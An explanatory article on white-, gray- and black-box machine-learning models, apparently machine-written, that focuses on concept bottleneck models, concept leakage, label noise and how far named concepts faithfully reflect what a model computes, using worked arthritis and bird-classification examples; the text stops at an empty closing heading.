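# Gray-box, black-box and white-box models: accuracy, transparency and ease of correction

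## What white-box, gray-box and black-box mean

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer program fits to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's blood values, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a price. During training, the program adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs are close to the right answers in the data. People classify these models by how well a person can follow the steps from input to output. A person can follow every step in a white-box model, but nobody can do so in a black-box model, even with access to all its internal numbers. In a gray-box model, people can read and change some of the quantities or parts that produce the output, but the rest is opaque.

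A doctor who can follow a model's steps can spot a wrong one and sometimes fix it, while the user of an opaque model can usually see only that an answer looks odd. Opaque models are often thought to be more accurate, though some researchers dispute this. Gray-box models are meant to keep most of that accuracy while still giving a person something to read and correct.

### Four common kinds of model

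A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia and de França, 2024) explains how to read the coefficient $\beta_i$. When $x_i$ increases by one unit, the prediction increases by $\beta_i$. The input's total contribution to a single prediction is $\beta_i x_i$.

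A straight line for every input is a strong assumption. A generalized additive model keeps the sum and replaces each line with a curve:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The curve for age might stay flat until sixty and then climb. Because the effects only add up, a person can print each curve separately and sum their heights to get the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed function then turns the sum into a probability. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. The best-known modern version is probably the Explainable Boosting Machine, which builds its curves from many small corrections in sequence. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen transparent methods, including this one.

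A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability* (Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas, 2020) includes a small one for breast cancer, from a dataset of 64 patients and 52 healthy people. In one example, the tree classifies a 51-year-old with a glucose level of 103 as a patient. It uses only three tests, which find that the person's age is above 37, their HOMA (an index of insulin resistance) is at most 2.36 and their glucose is above 91.5.

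A neural network consists of layers, each a row of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function to it and passes the result to the next layer. Each step is basic arithmetic, but a network may have thousands or billions of weights, and usually nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers computed in the middle layers.

A short decision tree or a small linear or additive model is a white box, and a large neural network is a black box. A network is a gray box if, partway through, it computes values for concepts people can name, such as "bone spurs", and bases its answer partly on them.

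### From engineering to machine learning

Engineers used these color terms first. "Black box" spread from the radar laboratories of the Second World War as a name for a unit described only by its inputs and outputs. The mathematician Norbert Wiener later contrasted it with the white box, which is built to a known structural plan. System identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of machines and processes from measurements, uses both terms and adds "gray box" for models in between. In this field, a white-box model comes from first principles such as Newton's laws, and a black-box model is a flexible general formula fitted to measured inputs and outputs. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) defines a gray-box model as one with components of both kinds.

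Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, make a whole palette of this: snow-white, off-white, smoke-grey, steel-grey, slate-grey, pit-black. Their off-white is what other engineers simply call gray-box. Theory gives the form of the equations, and some physical constants are missing:

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u(t), \theta), \qquad \hat{y}(t \mid \theta) = h(x(t), u(t), \theta)$$

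Here $u$ is the input, $x$ the machine's internal state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $\hat{y}$ the predicted output and $\theta$ the unknown constants. The engineer takes $f$ and $h$ from theory, runs the machine, records the real outputs $y(t)$, and picks the $\theta$ that minimizes the sum of squared errors $\sum_t \|y(t) - \hat{y}(t \mid \theta)\|^2$.

Models further along the palette use less detailed physics. For an electric motor with voltage $u$, speed $\omega$ and load $L$, a few lines of reasoning give $\dot{\omega} = \alpha\omega + \beta u + L$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ combine the winding resistance, the friction, the rotor's inertia and the magnetic field, which can't be determined separately from input-output data. Another example is water heated by an immersion heater. A linear model from voltage to temperature fails, but a linear model from the *square* of the voltage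 works, because the temperature depends on heating power, which is proportional to the voltage squared. Physics is used only to choose that input, and the rest of the model is fitted to data.

Engineers like gray-box models because their coefficients have physical meaning. *Grey-box state-space identification of nonlinear mechanical vibrations* (2018) contrasts these with black-box coefficients, which have no direct interpretation. The gray-box models also need far fewer parameters. Schoukens and Ljung warn that a flaw in the physical equations can corrupt the estimates of the physical constants, because the estimated values then partly compensate for the flaw. This warning also matters for machine learning.

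In system identification, the color still refers to where a model's structure came from, whereas in machine learning it mostly refers to whether a person can follow the model. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a gray-box structure to control engineers who know something about their system, and a black-box one otherwise. Its basic black box is the ARX model, which predicts the next output as a weighted sum of past inputs and outputs. In the simplest case that is $\hat{y}(t) = -a_1 y(t-1) + b_1 u(t-1)$, with two coefficients. Most machine-learning researchers would call this a white box because anyone can work it out on paper, but an engineer calls it black because no physics went into it.

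### What machine learning calls gray

Within machine learning, "gray-box" still has several meanings. Aldeia and de França use it for models that fall between the white-box and black-box ends of the range. Pintelas and colleagues apply it to any ensemble that contains both white and black models, such as a linear regression plus a neural network. In *An interpretable semi-supervised classifier using two different strategies for amended self-labeling* (2020), Grau, Sengupta and colleagues use it for a transparent model trained on the outputs of an opaque one.

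Grau and colleagues' method is for the common case where a dataset has few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. They train a black box on the labeled examples, use it to label the others, and then train a white box, such as a rule list, on the enlarged set. Some of the new labels will be wrong, so the method can weight each one, for example by the black box's confidence in it. Across 55 datasets, they report better predictions than earlier self-labeling methods.

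Pintelas and colleagues use a variant that adds only the black box's most confident labels, retrains the black box and repeats, which should keep wrong labels out. In a footnote, Grau and colleagues call the ensemble strongly inspired by their own earlier work and find the repetition odd for a method that already uses confidence. Pintelas and colleagues tested the variant on six datasets from schools, finance and medicine, with labels for 10 to 50 percent of the examples. It did better than the purely transparent version in most cases, chiefly when labels were scarce. At 40 and 50 percent the two often did equally well, and on one of the cancer datasets a plain tree did better. Compared with the purely opaque version, the variant did clearly worse on both school datasets, better on one credit dataset and about the same on the other three. These results are decent evidence that using a black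 box to add labels helps when few examples are labeled, but weaker evidence that the resulting model matches a black box.

This procedure produced the breast-cancer tree above, whose every step a reader can follow. The black box was used only during training, so it seems more natural to call the tree a white box trained with the help of a black box. From here on, "gray box" means that the model making the prediction is partly transparent. A model that mixes transparent and opaque parts, such as a scientific equation and a network, qualifies as long as the opaque part still contributes to the output.

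Adding a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, does not make a black-box model gray-box. One such method, LIME, fits a small transparent model to the black-box model's behavior around a single case. Pintelas and colleagues count LIME as gray-box too, but the black-box model still makes the prediction, and Billa and colleagues point out that such an approximation may misrepresent how it did so.

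### Access is a separate matter

In software testing, the colors describe what the tester may see. A black-box tester feeds a program inputs and checks the outputs, a white-box tester reads the source code, and a gray-box tester has partial knowledge of the internals. AI auditors similarly distinguish black-box access (they may send queries) from white-box access (they may inspect the weights).

Having access to a model's internals is different from understanding them, though the literature runs the two together. Aldeia and de França collect definitions of "black box" that range from a component that reveals nothing of its design, through one whose visible structure is too complex to grasp, to a model that is merely proprietary. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a linear model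 for yes-or-no outcomes, and cites interpretability as a reason. Such a model is closed to an applicant who cannot see the weights, but an employee with access to them can understand it. Anyone can download a large language model with public weights and look at every number, but it is still a black box in the sense used here, because seeing the numbers is not enough to understand how it works.

### Lipton's three levels

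Even with full access, "a person can follow it" is vague. Lipton, a computer scientist, separates three things that the phrase might mean.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Researchers can test this on people, although no standard protocol exists. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and describes an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output.

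A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an explanation that makes sense by itself, such as a tree node labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A generalized additive model with thirty curves is too complex to grasp all at once, but each curve can be read alone, so Billa and colleagues classify such models as decomposable. Lipton is wary of this level of transparency because a readable weight describes the model and may be a poor guide to the world. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

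Lipton's definition of algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Billa and colleagues instead use the term for models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include any network with public weights, so Lipton's definition is more useful.

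*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't seem to hold in every case. A person can compute a linear model with three inputs called V1, V2 and V3 by hand in seconds without knowing what any part of it means, so the model is simulatable but not decomposable. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, often starts from random expressions and evolves them. The resulting formula may be easy to simulate even when nobody can predict which one the search will find.

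### Size and reader

Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Billa and colleagues include a linear model that also receives products and powers of its inputs, up to the third degree. With twenty inputs, this model has 1,770 terms before training prunes any, too many for a person to make sense of. A tree twenty tests deep can have about a million endings, yet each prediction passes through at most twenty tests, so a single decision is easy to trace even when the whole tree is too large to follow.

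According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), how simple a model must be also depends on who uses it. An actuary will get through more curves than a patient will. Still, Lipton thinks human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. People may disagree about whether a model with fifty weights is simple enough, but hardly about one with fifty million.

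### Accuracy, transparency and editability

*Accuracy* is the share of right answers, or the average size of the error, on cases not used in training. A common procedure, which Pintelas and colleagues follow, splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Billa and colleagues also test on data that differ systematically from the training set, which is harder and more realistic. A model can score well and still follow a bad rule. Lipton recalls a model of pneumonia deaths that gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The data supported this because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would have put them in danger.

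*Transparency* has no agreed unit. Billa and colleagues decline to measure it, and mention an earlier comparison whose criteria surprisingly ranked decision trees low. Here it depends mainly on what a person can read and how much of the prediction the readable parts account for. The second is called coverage. Suppose a model puts a house at 50,000 above the average price, with 45,000 coming from readable terms and 5,000 from an opaque network. Coverage is then 90 percent. If one part raises the price and the other lowers it, a share of a single prediction no longer makes sense, and it is better to ask how much of the variation across many predictions the readable part explains.

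*Editability* is how reliably and easily a person can make a wanted change without causing unwanted ones. An intervention replaces an internal value for one input and recomputes the output, while a model edit lasts and affects all later inputs. If the clinic using the breast-cancer tree buys a glucose meter that reads 12 units higher than the old one, the tree's cut-off of 91.5 should become 103.5.

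The edit succeeds if the case that prompted it now comes out as intended, so the 51-year-old with a reading of 103 has to pass the glucose test. Reach is whether related cases change too. The rules that Pintelas and colleagues read off the tree also use 91.5 for people under 37, so the number must appear in at least two places, and changing only one would leave younger patients with the old meter's cut-off. Unrelated cases should stay as they were, which in a tree is automatic for everyone whose path doesn't include an altered test. Predictability is whether the editor can tell in advance which outputs will change. This takes a minute's reading with this tree, while with a large network the usual way to find out is to make the change and run tests. The last criterion is how much labor, data and computing time the edit takes. Editing the tree means changing two numbers in a file. A network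 has no single number for the glucose cut-off, so the clinic would probably have to collect new readings and train it again.

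## How a model is built around named concepts

A designer can build a network so that some of its internal numbers represent named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out what is now the standard method. The model first estimates from an image the values of concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs", and then computes its answer from those values alone. The layer that holds the values is called the bottleneck because everything the model uses from the image has to pass through it.

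Around 2009, researchers built models around named concepts to recognize faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate, which suggested that using named concepts reduced accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed how to convert almost any modern network into a concept bottleneck model. The designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty during training for every unit whose value is far from the correct value of its concept.

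### A detector and a label predictor

The model consists of two functions. A detector $g$ maps the input $x$ to $k$ concept values, and a label predictor $f$ maps those values to the output:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

The hats mark estimates. Each training example needs an input $x$, the true concept values $c$ and the right answer $y$. After training, the model needs only $x$.

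Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital wants to flag severe arthritis in knee x-rays. The detector is a large network that produces three values between 0 and 1: $n$ for a narrowed joint space, $s$ for bone spurs, and $t$ for a visible tag that the hospital's portable scanner prints on its images. The label predictor adds them up with fixed weights and turns the score $z$ into a probability $p$:

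$$z = -2 + 2.5n + 1.5s + 1.2t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For one patient the detector gives $n = 0.2$, $s = 0.4$ and $t = 1$. The score is $-2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 0.3$ and the probability is 0.57, so the model flags the knee. The tag adds more to the score than the joint space and the spurs together. It is a spurious feature, because a scanner tag is not a medical sign of arthritis. It has a positive weight because staff take the portable scanner to patients who can't walk to the x-ray room, and many of those patients have bad knees.

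This model is a gray box because a reader can check the arithmetic from the three values to 0.57 but cannot follow how the detector arrived at $n = 0.2$.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training uses two losses, which are measures of error that the program tries to make small. The concept loss $L_C$ compares each estimated concept value with the true one, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the final output with the right answer. For quantities such as a severity grade, Koh and colleagues use the squared error. For yes-or-no concepts they use the cross-entropy:

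$$L_C(\hat{c}_j, c_j) = -c_j \log \hat{c}_j - (1 - c_j)\log(1 - \hat{c}_j)$$

If a knee has bone spurs, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an estimate of 0.4 gives about 0.92.

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately. The detector minimizes the concept loss, and the label predictor minimizes $L_Y(f(c), y)$ using the true concept values. The label predictor therefore receives the detector's mistakes as input only when the model is in use.

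*Sequential* training fits the detector in the same way and then trains the label predictor on the detector's estimates by minimizing $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$ with $g$ fixed. If the detector is bad at finding bone spurs, the label predictor can learn to give them less weight. The concept values are the same as in independent training, because the task loss never changes the detector.

*Joint* training fits both parts at once:

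$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $i$ runs over the training examples and $j$ over the concepts. The detector can now shift its concept values in whatever way improves the final answer, which tends to help accuracy. The risk is leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond the named concept.

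The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the concept values to their labels. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, the model approaches sequential training. No single setting suits every task. Koh and colleagues used 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds, and when they tried 0.01 on the knees, the concept values no longer matched their labels well. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same two tasks with the same values of $\lambda$, and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on the choice of $\lambda$.

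### Knees and birds

The knee task used 36,369 x-ray observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels, from 0 to 3. The model uses ten concepts that radiologists had graded on each x-ray. Two concern narrowing of the joint space, four bone spurs, and four sclerosis, a hardening of the bone. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other concepts, such as cysts, because each was absent from at least 95 percent of the training x-rays.

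The Initiative's radiologists looked for spurs and sclerosis only in people who had a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some point. For everyone else, the researchers set these concepts to zero. So some concept labels depend on the grade, which may make the grade easier to predict from them.

The bird task is to identify which of 200 species a photo shows, using a dataset of 11,788 photos. Crowdworkers without expertise in birds had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on each photo and often disagreed, for example on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photo of that species the same values. They then kept the 112 attributes that hold for at least ten species. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also gives males and females the same colors in species where the sexes differ.

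The table gives the errors of Koh and colleagues' models. The knee columns show the root mean square error, which measures how far predictions typically are from the true value, and the bird columns show the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
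| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (by probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (by probe) |

The sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network on knees, but every bottleneck model did worse on birds. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable overall, which seems generous for the independent and sequential bird models, since they made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network. Joint training closed most of that gap. It also had the lowest attribute error, so the average concept error doesn't show whether the gain came from leakage.

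The bottleneck probably suits knee grading because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. For knees, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training set to match the ordinary network. For birds, the joint and ordinary models were more accurate at every training set size.

Koh and colleagues explain part of this with a simplified case in which everything is linear. The input has $d$ numbers, there are $k$ concepts, and both the concept labels and the answers contain random noise. Let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concept labels divided by the variance of the noise in the answers. Call a model's error above the unavoidable minimum its excess error. With a very large training set, the excess errors of an independently trained bottleneck and an ordinary model satisfy

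$$\frac{\text{excess error of bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of ordinary model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and $r = 0.1$, the bottleneck's excess error is at most a tenth of the ordinary model's. If the concept labels are much noisier than the answers, say $r = 10$, the bound rises to about nine tenths, so the guaranteed improvement is small. Concepts help most when they are few and people can label them reliably. The result assumes that the concepts contain everything needed to predict the answer, but real lists often leave something out.

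Concepts can also protect against spurious features. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photos and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species was paired with one kind of place in training, and the pairings were reshuffled for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7 percent of the test images wrong, and the bottleneck models between 48 and 50 percent. Black wings occur in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, so a detector for that concept is less likely to rely on the background. Koh and colleagues caution that the protection depends on which concepts are used and on what changes between training and test. Including a scanner tag among the concepts, for example, could make a model less accurate if another hospital puts tags on all its x-rays.

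### Reading concepts from an ordinary network

A special model would be less necessary if an ordinary network already represented bone spurs internally. Koh and colleagues checked whether it did using linear probes. A probe is a small linear model trained to predict a concept from the numbers in one of the network's layers.

The probes did clearly worse than the bottleneck models. On knees, the correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the best probe and 0.84 for the bottlenecks. On birds, the F1 score, which rewards finding the attributes that are present without false alarms, was 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the bottleneck. F1 is a fairer measure here than the error rate, which was 9.3 percent for the probe, because only about one attribute in ten is present on average and a detector that always predicted "absent" would have about the same error rate.

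These results show that the two networks did not organize their internal representations around the concepts the experts listed. The information may still have been present, since a nonlinear probe might have recovered more, and the researchers probed only one layer for birds. Still, a designer who knows which concepts matter is better off training the model to represent them than hoping it learns them on its own.

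A network can also learn to predict concepts as a side task while computing its answer separately. This version had the lowest error in identifying birds, at 16.2 percent. However, its answer doesn't depend on the concept values, so correcting a concept value doesn't change the answer.

### Soft and hard values, linear and nonlinear predictors

A concept value can be soft or hard. A soft value is a probability such as 0.4, or the raw score behind it (the logit). A hard value is 0 or 1. In the arthritis example, rounding at 0.5 turns $n$ and $s$ into 0 and leaves $t$ at 1. The score drops to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31, so the model no longer flags the knee.

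Hard values are easier to read, but they discard the detector's uncertainty. The error of Koh and colleagues' joint bird model rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent when they used probabilities instead of logits, even though both are soft values. They suspect that squeezing the values into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell when they rounded the values in models whose concepts came from automated sources. They attribute the loss to rounding having removed leakage.

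The label predictor can be linear or nonlinear. A linear predictor has one weight per concept for each possible answer, so a person can read off what each concept contributed. But 112 attributes and 200 species make 22,400 weights, so a person can realistically inspect only one species at a time. A linear predictor also can't express a rule such as "spurs matter only if the joint space is narrow" unless the designer adds that combination as a separate concept.

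A nonlinear predictor can learn such rules, but it makes the second half of the model opaque as well. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for the knee task, so a person could read the ten concept values but not see how the model combined them. Replacing the network with a linear predictor left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the nonlinear predictor improved accuracy little on that task.

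A predictor of any form that depends on many concepts is sensitive to small errors in each. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with a model that checks Sudoku boards. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are satisfied. If the detector has an independent 1 percent chance of getting each concept wrong, it makes at least one error on 24 percent of boards.

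### Concepts that people label

Someone has to choose the concepts and supply their values for training. Human labels give the designer the most control but are expensive. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that annotation costs grow in proportion to the number of concepts. Labeling the 312 attributes on 11,788 bird photos takes nearly 3.7 million judgments.

Even then the labels contain mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept models, and found noisy labels in six and subjective concepts in eight. According to *ClinNet* (2026), expert readers of knee x-rays also disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, mostly in early disease. In Koh and colleagues' dataset, two radiologists read the grade and the joint space, but only one judged the spurs and the sclerosis.

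Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from wrong concept labels by flipping labels at random in the training data. On birds, accuracy fell from 74.3 percent with clean labels to 50.4 percent with a fifth of them flipped, and to 4.0 percent with two fifths flipped. Accuracy on a dataset of animals fell less, from 86.5 to 82.3 and then 41.9 percent. Most of the damage was to about 23 percent of the bird attributes, and for 189 of the 200 species these included the five attributes with the most weight.

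This test is harsh, because flipping half the labels would leave pure noise and two fifths is close to that. Real annotators also mostly confuse similar things. Training methods can reduce the harm too. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss and finds that flipped labels then do little harm to some models. But the results show that a concept model can be only as good as its concept labels, which an ordinary network doesn't need.

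Careful labels don't guarantee a good detector either. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system that grades arthritis from named features, uses manual labels for bone spurs. Its agreement with those labels was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 75 test images per site, kappa was 0.58 on the inner side of the thigh bone and only 0.10 on the outer side, even though the outer side had scored 0.67 on the images used to tune the system. The grades depend mainly on the joint space. Without that feature, the system recognized none of the most severe cases, down from 88 percent.

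### Concepts that a language model proposes

Many current systems avoid most of the human labor. The designer asks a language model what each class looks like and gets phrases such as "long orange beak". An image-text model then scores how well each phrase fits each image. The usual choice is CLIP, a network that turns images and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. For an image vector $e$ and a phrase vector $t_j$, the concept value is the cosine of the angle between them:

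$$s_j = \frac{e \cdot t_j}{\|e\| \, \|t_j\|}$$

The final part of the model is a linear predictor that computes the label from these scores. Some systems use the scores directly as concept values, while others use them as training labels for a separate detector.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates concepts with only six calls to a language model per class. On a dataset with 100 classes, it produced about 26 concepts per class, and removing duplicates and phrases longer than 30 characters left 17. That could still leave well over a thousand concepts in all, which is a lot for a person to read.

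The phrases can be wrong, incomplete or impossible to see in a photo. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, give "spicy" and "loud" as examples of concepts a photo can't show, and note that others may be of little use in predicting the answer or impossible to learn from the available images. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that scoring concepts against a single vector for the whole image is too coarse to match a phrase about a small detail. Their system learns which image regions matter for each concept, and has the language model write its phrases from descriptions gathered from specialist websites.

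Skirzyński and colleagues compared sources of concepts on a task where the right concepts are known. The images show cartoon robots, and a hidden rule sorts them into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network got 88 percent right. A basic concept model got 84.5 percent with the concepts of the true rule and 77.6 percent with the concepts that annotators would list from the training images. Those images contained only six of the ten kinds of foot, and 40 percent of the test robots had one of the missing kinds. Accuracy was 71.9 percent when CLIP supplied the labels for the annotators' list, and 72.7 percent with concepts written by a language model.

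The order is plausible, but the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks. The models with automated concepts also used a different training method, and CLIP probably represents birds better than invented robots.

A small number of expert labels can correct some of the errors image-text models make when labeling concepts. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that these models often mislabel single images but still place similar images near each other. Experts label a small sample, and a Gaussian process extends their labels to all other images. This statistical method estimates a value from nearby labeled points and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. In tests on four datasets, the resulting concept values were more accurate than those from image-text models alone, even when experts labeled just 1 percent of the data, which would be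 about 360 x-rays for the knee dataset.

### Concepts found inside a trained network

Another approach takes the concepts from a network that already does the task well, rather than from a list written in advance. Researchers look for whatever features the network has learned and name them afterwards, whereas Koh and colleagues used probes to look for the experts' concepts.

De Santis and colleagues find the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's numbers $a$ as a longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $a$ from it:

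$$h = \max\big(0,\; W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \mu \sum_j |h_j|$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by the constant $\mu$, keeps most entries of $h$ at zero. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognizable thing, such as a striped wing.

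To name an entry, the researchers show a language model that accepts images ten pictures that strongly activate the entry and ten that don't. They treat the name as "only a hypothesis", so the language model then labels about 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25, as showing the named property or not. The researchers then train a new detector on these labels and a linear label predictor on the detector's output, as in sequential training. They report better accuracy than earlier concept models that use the same number of concepts per decision.

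This process needs no human labeling, but it requires considerable computation. At 25 images per grid, labeling 1,000 images takes 40 queries per concept, so a model with 300 concepts would need about 12,000 queries. The language model can also mislabel images, and does so slightly more often with grids than with single images.

Automatic discovery also tends to produce too many concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) therefore builds the list one concept at a time. Each round adds the concept that best explains the cases where the growing model's predictions still differ from those of an opaque reference model. The finished model's accuracy is close to the reference model's, and it uses fewer concepts than comparable methods. It can also stop after a few concepts on easy images and use more on hard ones.

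*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that features discovered in images also miss abstract or relational concepts and context that isn't visible. In the arthritis case, searching the images wouldn't find "pain for more than a year".

It could well find the scanner tag, though, because the tag helps to predict severity in the hospital's data. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses language models to score each discovered concept and drops those that describe shortcuts such as the background. Such a filter might remove the tag from the arthritis model's list. If the hospital keeps the tag, a doctor can at least see that it added 1.2 to the score.

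## Whether a concept means what its name says

In the arthritis example, a doctor can see that the value named "bone spurs" added 0.6 to the score. This is useful only if the value stands for bone spurs. Training brings it closer to the radiologists' labels, but it may also respond to other things in the x-ray, and the doctor can't tell from the name whether it does.

### Five conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is a June 2026 technical report by the company Guide Labs about its own language model, Steerling-8B. It defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description for people. The five conditions it sets apply to any gray box, including the arthritis model.

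The variable has to be part of the computation that produces the output. The spur value $s$ meets this condition because $1.5s$ is a term in the score.

The variable's stated contribution has to predict what happens when someone changes the variable. If $\Delta z$ is the observed change in the score and $\widehat{\Delta z}$ is the change worked out beforehand from the stated contributions, then

$$|\Delta z - \widehat{\Delta z}| \le \xi$$

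for some small tolerance $\xi$. Raising $s$ from 0.4 to 0.9 should add $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and it does so exactly, because the score is a plain sum. A label predictor with several layers has no single weight to calculate from, so its stated contributions would need testing.

The change has to be of a kind that occurred in training. The model will return a score for $s = 5$, but the detector never produces such a value, so training did nothing to make that score sensible.

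The description has to be accurate. "Bone spurs" must describe everything that $s$ responds to.

Finally, the named variables must account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the model must report the remainder. In the arthritis model, they account for 100 percent, because the x-ray affects the score only through the three named values.

Anyone with access to the model can check the first three conditions by running it, and can usually calculate coverage too. The accuracy of the description is harder to establish because it requires comparing the variable with the world. Guide Labs leaves the tolerance and the coverage threshold open, so whether a model meets the conditions depends on the numbers someone picks. A model can also meet all five conditions even if its detector is opaque.

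### Decodable and used

Under the first condition, predicting a concept from a network's layer with a probe isn't enough to show that the network uses the concept, though people often conclude from such a result that the network "knows" it. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the network's output is $3a_1$. If $a_2$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, a probe can read the patient's sex from the layer without error, even though changing $a_2$ never changes the output.

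Guide Labs cites earlier studies in which probes scored well even on randomized embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. More careful probing methods avoid some of these false discoveries, but finding a concept in a model still doesn't show that the model uses it.

A better test is to change the variable and watch the output. This can still mislead if the change puts the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary operation, because the output may then change for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. A bottleneck model avoids the problem of unused concepts because its answer depends only on the concept values, but this doesn't establish what those values contain.

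### How a value comes to carry more than its name

An invented example shows how leakage gets extra information into a concept's value. A model has only one concept, "bone spurs", and all 100 knees in the set have bone spurs. Of these knees, 50 are severe cases and 50 are mild.

The true concept value is 1 for every knee, so it can't separate severe from mild. If the detector outputs 0.65 for all of them, the label predictor can do no better than give each knee a probability of 0.5. The task loss is then 0.69 per knee.

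The detector, however, sees the whole x-ray, including how narrow the joint space is. Suppose training nudges its output to 0.62 for mild knees and 0.68 for severe ones. The label predictor can now use

$$z = 100\,(s - 0.65), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A mild knee gets a score of −3 and a probability of 0.05, and a severe one gets +3 and 0.95. The task loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05, while the average concept loss barely rises, from 0.431 to 0.432. Joint training will therefore favor this arrangement unless the concept loss has a very large weight.

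A doctor sees "bone spurs: 0.62" on one knee and "bone spurs: 0.68" on another, and correctly reads both as "present". The detector's accuracy on the concept is perfect, but the difference of 0.06, which looks like noise, determines the diagnosis.

When the doctor confirms that a mild knee has spurs and sets the value to 1, the score jumps to 35 and the probability to almost 1. The model had classified this knee correctly, but the doctor's change makes the classification wrong, even though the knee does have spurs.

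### The first demonstrations

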